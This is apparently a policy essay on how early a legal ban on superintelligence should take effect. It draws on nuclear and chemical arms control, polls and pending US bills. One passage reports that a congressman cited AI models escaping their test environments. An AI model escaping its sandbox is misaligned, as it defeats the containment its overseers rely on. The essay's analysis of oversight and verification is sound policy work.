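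Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f),

where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x/(1 − x)]. The table applies this to one significant quantity of 90% uranium, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The last column supposes that the plant would need a year to do the whole job.

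| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of work done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,100 kg | 0% | 12 months |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 64% | 4.3 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 9 days |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% | None |

A treaty that banned only uranium enriched to 90% would take effect when the country had finished. Even a 20% limit would leave just five weeks before it finished, about as long as the IAEA might take to notice. A 3.67% limit, enough for many power reactors, would leave over four months, and the country would need a much larger stockpile to start from.

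A ban triggered at superintelligence is like the limit at 90%. Nobody knows whether human-level AI is more like 3.67% uranium or 60%.

### The one-year aim of the 2015 Iran deal

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Before Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), American officials thought Iran's breakout time was two or three months. The deal aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade.

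So the negotiators chose the window they wanted and set limits on precursors to produce it. Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

If each centrifuge did 0.9 SWU a year, all of them together would do about 4,550 a year. One bomb's worth in the table above takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, or 4,400 if Iran used up its permitted stockpile first. With the stockpile, enrichment would have taken roughly 11 to 12 months, though Iran might have shortened that by reinstalling centrifuges it had in storage. Building the weapon would have taken more time after that.

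Each limit depended on the others. With a large enough stockpile of 3.67% uranium, the same centrifuges could have enriched enough for a bomb in about five months. With ten times as many centrifuges, Iran could have done it from natural uranium in only about six weeks. An AI treaty that capped training runs but not the number of chips would leave a similar gap.

Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI. A negotiator who wanted a year's warning before superintelligence would need to know how quickly a given number of chips could turn today's models into a superintelligent one. Published estimates of how research speeds up are far too uncertain for that.

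### Lists of chemicals and a rule about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad ban with detailed lists. The ban covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. Under its "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

The second condition is especially useful because an inspector can check it. If a printing company says it wants a chemical for ink, but it uses one tonne a year and has bought 50, the inspector can ask it to explain the excess.

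Inspectors can't visit every company that owns something poisonous, so the treaty also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful uses | Main limit or reporting threshold | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Very few | One tonne per country, including all Schedule 1 chemicals | At declared facilities |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Some, including ink | Usually 1 tonne a year | Usually above 10 tonnes |
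| 3 | Phosgene | Many, including plastics | 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

The thresholds leave room for small-scale cheating. A plant using just under a tonne of thiodiglycol a year wouldn't have to report it, but could in theory make about 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas. That is enough to kill many people, though little compared with the thousands of tonnes that armies once kept. Similarly, AI developers could train many models just below a compute cap, and whether that mattered would depend on how dangerous a model below the cap could be.

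A separate club of exporting countries, the Australia Group, tries to stop the chemicals from reaching weapons makers. Its members began meeting in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. They agree which precursors and equipment need an export licence. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before allowing essentially the same sale. These controls are very similar to those on exporting AI chips, and neither can stop a country from making its own chemicals or chips.

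By July 2023, countries had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, a major success for arms control. Inspectors confirmed the destruction, but they could do so only for weapons that governments had declared or that somebody had found.

The treaty also needed its general-purpose criterion to cover new poisons. In March 2018, Russian agents attacked a former spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a nerve agent that wasn't on any schedule. The criterion already made it illegal, but members took 27 months to add Novichoks to the first schedule and bring the change into force. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would need a similarly broad rule behind it, or much faster updates.

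A ban based on purpose works less well against accidents. A chemical producer is unlikely to make tonnes of nerve gas by mistake, but an AI developer could build a superintelligence while intending to build something weaker. The ban would not cover that case unless the law also punished recklessness.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq was a member of the NPT when it began a secret nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared and found nothing wrong, because most of the illegal work was elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had abandoned after the Second World War. Much of the basic information about the method was public, but few people expected anyone to use such an inefficient method again.

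Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) found that the most significant changes in IAEA inspections came after 1991. The agency started a reform programme in 1993 and adopted a model "additional protocol" in 1997. Countries that accept the protocol have to provide more information and let inspectors visit more places that aren't declared facilities. But countries can refuse to sign it, and some still do.

Inspectors did better in North Korea, where in 1992 they found evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It probably still makes highly enriched uranium for weapons, according to *Armament and Disarmament*. Other governments had fourteen years of warning before the test, far longer than anyone is likely to have before superintelligence. They still didn't stop North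 Korea, because they couldn't agree on a bargain that would last and feared that attacking would start a war.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later attacked people with chlorine. International investigators concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules because cities worldwide use it to clean their water. The general-purpose criterion made the attack illegal, but tracking chlorine supplies could not have prevented it.

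Open-weight AI models could pose the same problem for a superintelligence ban that chlorine poses for the ban on chemical weapons. If millions of people already use a model for ordinary work, a law can punish those who misuse it but can't realistically prevent them from getting it.

Despite these failures, few countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine do even now. Inspections are only part of the reason, since many countries felt safe under American protection or never wanted the expense. But inspections made it easier for them to give up the bomb by providing some assurance that their neighbours had done the same.

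### Iran since the deal

Iran has tested almost every part of the system. An exile group revealed some of Iran's secret nuclear facilities in August 2002. The IAEA board took until February 2006 to report the matter to the UN Security Council, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). There was a delay in discovering the facilities, and then investigating them and deciding what to do took another three and a half years.

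The two sides also disagreed about when Iran had to report a new plant. The older rule required a country to provide the design 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, while the newer one requires it as soon as the country decides to build. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003, then went back to the older one in 2007 and cited it to justify building a plant at Fordow without telling the agency. An AI project could similarly be registered when a company plans it or just before training. The earlier date gives officials more time, but only if the developer is honest about its plans.

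Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA) until after the United States left it in May 2018, and began exceeding its limits in 2019. The deal had aimed for a breakout time of a year, meaning Iran would need that long to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In February 2023, an American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Iran did much of this openly, enriching uranium to 60% while inspectors watched, so monitoring detected the enrichment but didn't stop the breakout time from shrinking.

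The JCPOA had a provision for this, called snapback. Ordinarily, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions return automatically unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted, which a permanent member can veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later. Agreeing on the consequences in advance made the decision much faster, but it did not make Iran comply, and China and Russia deny that triggering snapback was valid.

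Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment plants that June. The first attack came a day after the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and on the day inspectors were due to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan. The agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

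According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA also can't establish the present amount or location of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which it estimated at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. The uranium was enriched to as much as 60%. At 42 kg per bomb, 440.9 kg is enough for about ten bombs.

A second American and Israeli campaign against Iran began in February 2026. The two sides signed a preliminary deal in June, but AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Iran would let inspectors visit only after a final deal. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on 19 November. In the previous quarter, they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

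The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, and the American intelligence director testified in March that enrichment hadn't resumed. The attack may well have delayed an Iranian bomb, but inspectors lost track of material they had previously been able to measure. An attack on a data centre could create a similar problem. It would destroy the chips and probably end any cooperation with inspectors, who would then have even less chance of finding copies of the model.

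### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Mauricio Baker examined nuclear inspections the same year and thought that, with enough preparation, checking an agreement about large AI projects would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a research institute in London, disagreed in an article titled "The nuclear governance model won't work for AI".

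The comparison is strongest for chips. Like enrichment plants, they are expensive, specialised and hard to make, and a large AI project needs thousands of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters. As with the 1946 rule about unauthorised mines, an inspector who finds a hidden cluster would not have to prove what its owner meant to do.

Most countries with nuclear power buy some or all of their fuel instead of running enrichment plants. Companies could similarly rent computing power from monitored data centres, so a limit on owning chips wouldn't have to stop people from using AI.

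But inspectors would find it harder to tell what a chip had been used for. Enriched uranium leaves tiny particles behind, and at Fordow inspectors found some that were 83.7% uranium-235, so they could demand an explanation. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks just like one that answered customers' questions. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, so that inspectors could check the training later. The snapshots would provide the kind of evidence that particles do for uranium, but somebody has to build the system and make it hard to tamper with.

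The comparison is weaker for model weights. Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen uranium is missing from the store. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector can't discover the theft by checking the inventory.

Ideas are even harder to control. A physicist who knows how to design a bomb still can't make one without plutonium or enriched uranium, and a better design can reduce the amount needed only to a point. Barnard and colleagues considered the problem manageable because uranium was indispensable, but said it would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Better algorithms move AI closer to that harder case by reducing the computing power it needs.

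Nuclear technology has improved too. The 1946 consultants noted that America's enrichment plants were enormous but that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuges use only a few per cent of the electricity those plants needed for the same work, which makes a secret plant much easier to hide. But that improvement took decades, while the compute needed to train a given AI model may be falling threefold every year.

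Barnard and colleagues concluded that the inspectors' agency must do its own research, because people who only police a technology soon fall behind it. This is good advice for AI but hard to apply, because an agency that kept up with the best AI research might have to build the systems it was supposed to prevent.

AI capability also has no agreed significant quantity. Physicists can calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and governments have tested over 2,000 bombs. Critics argue that the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg, but such disagreements are small. Proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, and nobody has built a superintelligence to check them against.

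Another difference is that power companies have no use for uranium enriched to 90%, because their reactors run well on fuel enriched to less than 5%. That leaves a large gap between what peaceful users want and what a weapon requires, and negotiators can set a limit within it. AI customers, however, nearly always want a more capable model, so a limit on AI would cost more, and companies would press governments every year to raise it.

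Superintelligence might be easier to ban than nuclear weapons in one respect. Whoever builds a nuclear weapon expects to control it, but many experts doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. A government that believed these experts would have its own reasons not to build one, but one that didn't would see superintelligence as the most powerful weapon ever made and want it at least as much as North Korea wanted nuclear weapons.

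Baker recommended building an incomplete inspection system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments were willing. The IAEA already had trained inspectors and decades of experience when it discovered its failure in Iraq, but still took six years to adopt the additional protocol. An AI inspectorate that found a similar gap might have only months to close it.

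## Whether earlier triggers can win political support

An early trigger leaves more time to respond, but it is harder to get through a legislature because it restricts more useful AI and takes effect when the danger is harder to see. For example, a cap on training compute might apply years before superintelligence and stop companies from building models that doctors and programmers want. A ban triggered at superintelligence is much easier to support because it takes away nothing that anyone uses today, but it leaves no time to respond.

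### Why so many different people could sign

Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who probably agree on little else, all signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories didn't have to agree on what was wrong with superintelligence, so they could sign because they feared extinction or mass unemployment, or for religious reasons. They also didn't have to agree on when to stop, so someone who wanted to halt AI development immediately could sign alongside someone who wanted to continue for another five years.

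A bill has to settle the trigger, the penalties, the regulator, the exemptions and what to do about China. If each decision keeps 85% of the remaining supporters, 44% of the original supporters are left. The real loss might be smaller, because the same people may object to several of the decisions, and a clear text can win over people who disliked a vague one.

Voters do disagree about such details. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, but they split almost evenly on who should oversee it: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Any particular choice of regulator could therefore displease most of the people who wanted caution.

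### The 2023 letter and the statements that followed

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had a much earlier and more definite trigger than the institute's later Statement. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused and no government forced one to.

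Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. TechYes reported that some experts thought it overstated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disagreed with the letter. Sam Altman thought it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, objected that it drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company four months later.

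GPT-4 had been out for about a week, so the letter asked people to give up its successors before they had seen much of what GPT-4 could do. Companies have since trained far more capable models without a catastrophe, so many people see the letter as a false alarm. That is a little unfair, since the letter didn't predict a catastrophe within six months. But a trigger set early enough to be useful will nearly always look premature for a while.

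The 2025 Statement has more than twice as many signatures and many more signers from outside technology. The vaguer trigger probably helped, but AI had also improved enormously, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement of July 2026, specified no trigger. It called only for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was mild enough for OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive to sign, and OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their involvement is good evidence that the leading companies would accept preparations for a slowdown, but weak evidence that they would accept a slowdown on any particular date.

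### Who opposes the Sanders–Casar bill

S. 5493 was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It has not become law. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games.

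Its opponents have quite different objections:

- President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.
- Some people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, as Casar acknowledged to Roll Call.
- The libertarian critique in Reason is that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it had done no harm.
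- The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".
- Other critics think talk of doom is itself a way of advertising AI, and would rather regulate its present effects on people, Axios reported.

A later trigger would satisfy only some of these people. It would address much of the libertarian objection, because it would not restrict today's models. It would not satisfy Trump, who wants to reach the endpoint first, or a company worried about China.

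Opponents also have a lot of money. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the billionaires who had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

Casar thinks a narrower bill, limited to recursive self-improvement, might attract Republicans. There are some signs of this. Sanders and Bannon attended the same conference on AI in September, and both oppose new data centres. In the House, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, federal evaluators would test how well frontier models do AI research by themselves and could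 ask companies to estimate how much AI development happens without human review.

But Harrigan has agreed only to measure self-improvement, not to ban it. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is closer to what Casar wants. It would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Republicans who like the monitoring bill may well reject Khanna's.

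Bipartisan support can also require concessions. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have drafted a frontier safety bill. An aide to Trahan said in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that the final version would require companies to do whatever an outside verifier considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It could stop California from capping the compute that companies use for AI self-improvement, and nobody yet knows whether the verifiers would be as strict as such a cap.

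### What voters say they want

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was too slow.

People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that a Minnesota truck driver's main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A ban on automated AI research might not help him, since companies could keep improving driverless trucks without automating their research. He might prefer a tax on them, or a law requiring a human driver.

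Support for stopping also falls when pollsters offer a milder option. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping that month. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. None of these questions covered where a limit should be or which models people would give up for it.

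Two surveys come closer to testing different triggers. The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about both "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025, for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The table lists the limits from the latest trigger to the earliest.

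| Limit | Poll | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | AI Policy Institute | Disagree | 82% |
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | Future of Life Institute | Less restrictive development | 64% |
| No expert-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | Future of Life Institute | Less restrictive development | 57% |
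| No AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% |
| No AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Support fell by only seven points when the limit moved from superhuman to expert-level AI. This is the best evidence that voters might accept an earlier trigger. Nearly half of them expected expert-level AI within two years, so their support can't be explained by thinking it was remote. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and the poll mentioned no drawback to either limit, such as a medicine arriving later.

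Support depended far more on the alternative offered than on the ban's trigger. Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Those standards included preventing AI from evading human control, so some people who chose them may have expected them to prevent the same disasters as a ban. Others may dislike bans in general. Either way, a legislator can't count on 63% of voters to support stopping AI at today's level.

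The 82% figure is less impressive than it seems, because the AI Policy Institute only asked people to agree or disagree with a reasonable-sounding statement, and many respondents tend to agree with such statements. It also used online panels that people choose to join, though it weighted the answers to match the electorate.

Opposition to data centres suggests that early limits can be popular. A limit on building them would apply even before training, and in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by The Star, 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community. They mainly objected to electricity costs, water use and noise, which are concerns people can have without any view on superintelligence. They are therefore useful but unreliable allies for people who want to limit compute, because a company could win over many of them by moving the data centre to another state and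 paying for its own power station.

### How much voters care, and whether it will last

Legislators may ignore a large majority that cares very little about an issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A company that might lose billions of dollars will lobby much harder than a voter who ranks AI behind prices and healthcare.

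Republicans and Democrats may also come to disagree more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they gave almost the same answers about controlling powerful AI. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If Republicans come to see an AI ban as a Democratic cause, they may oppose details that they now support in polls.

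### Agreements that tighten in stages

One way around the trade-off is to start with a modest measure and tighten it later. Governments did this with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve production of the main ones by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Members can vote to tighten the limit on a listed chemical without every country having to ratify the change.

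Chemical companies could sell substitutes, though, and scientists had already measured a hole in the ozone layer. An AI company has no substitute for a more capable model and would fight the later stages harder.

The early stages for AI would involve collecting information and hiring experts. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes 23 preparatory measures, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* asks for a special committee of both houses to deal with automated research. A false alarm at this stage does little damage, because it only leads officials to ask more questions.

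The main danger is that the process stalls after an early stage. California passed its transparency law in September 2025, and Becker introduced a bill to cap compute for self-improvement more than 14 months later. If the state needed three more stages and each took 14 months, they would take 42 months in total, longer than the three-year window in the earlier worked example at the 2025 pace. Companies may also support the first stage in the hope of avoiding the next.

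Even some legislators seem to doubt that laws will come quickly enough. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But companies can abandon a voluntary agreement, as Anthropic did with its own promise to pause.

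### Laws that wait for a measured threshold

A legislature could instead pass the whole law now and have the restrictions begin when AI reaches a measured threshold. Legislators who think AI will never reach it can vote for the law and expect to give up little. In the earlier worked example, passing the law in advance shortened the response lag by 19 months.

A legislature that agrees to a future restriction can still change its mind when the restriction is about to take effect. In 1985, Congress passed a law to cut federal spending automatically whenever the forecast deficit exceeded a yearly target. It relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced them in 1990, when it faced enormous automatic cuts. A law that would stop the country's most valuable companies from training new models would come under at least as much pressure.

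False alarms would give opponents of an earlier trigger their best argument, and they could be common even with a good test. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 18 models and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

An inspection after each alarm would reduce the number of unjustified bans. If inspectors confirmed 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, about 16 dangerous models and five harmless ones would face a ban. More than three-quarters of the bans would be justified, but the system would miss four dangerous models instead of two.

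A company could use the model for research during the inspection, but a law could forbid this for a fixed period, such as 60 days. Each false alarm would then stop the company from using one model for two months, which is expensive but much easier to defend than an indefinite ban. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill could supply some of the measurements, but it would let the government request figures only from companies that have testing agreements with it. A company could avoid the test by not signing an agreement, unless another law made it compulsory.

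### Waiting for an accident

Some politicians may prefer to wait until the danger is obvious. People are unlikely to dismiss an accident as a false alarm if it has hurt somebody, and legislators do respond to accidents. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and by 23 July House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, cited models' escapes from their test environments when he backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

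Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Two months after the attack, the Associated Press reported that Congress had done little to rein in the industry. Public opinion about the pace of AI may not have changed much either. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, AP-NORC put the figure at 64%. The two polls offered different answer choices, so the comparison could have missed a modest change, but there was clearly no large shift.

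An accident can also direct attention to the wrong precursor. After a hacking incident, legislators naturally think about hacking and off switches, while the automated research that could shorten the window continues without visible harm. People may also disagree about what an accident means, as Kaplan and Amodei did about the attack on Hugging Face.

The accident also has to happen early enough. Suppose that accidents serious enough to move Congress happen at random, once every two years on average. The chance of at least one in the next T months is

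1 − e^(−T/24).

If the window is 36 months, Congress takes 20 months to pass a law and enforcement takes another month, the accident has to happen in the first 15 months. The chance of that is about 46%. If legislators had already drafted the bill and could pass it in two months, an accident in the first 33 months would be early enough, and the chance would rise to 75%. If progress were twice as fast, the window would be 18 months. A Congress that started drafting after the accident would then always be too late, while one with a bill ready would still have a 46% chance of acting in time.
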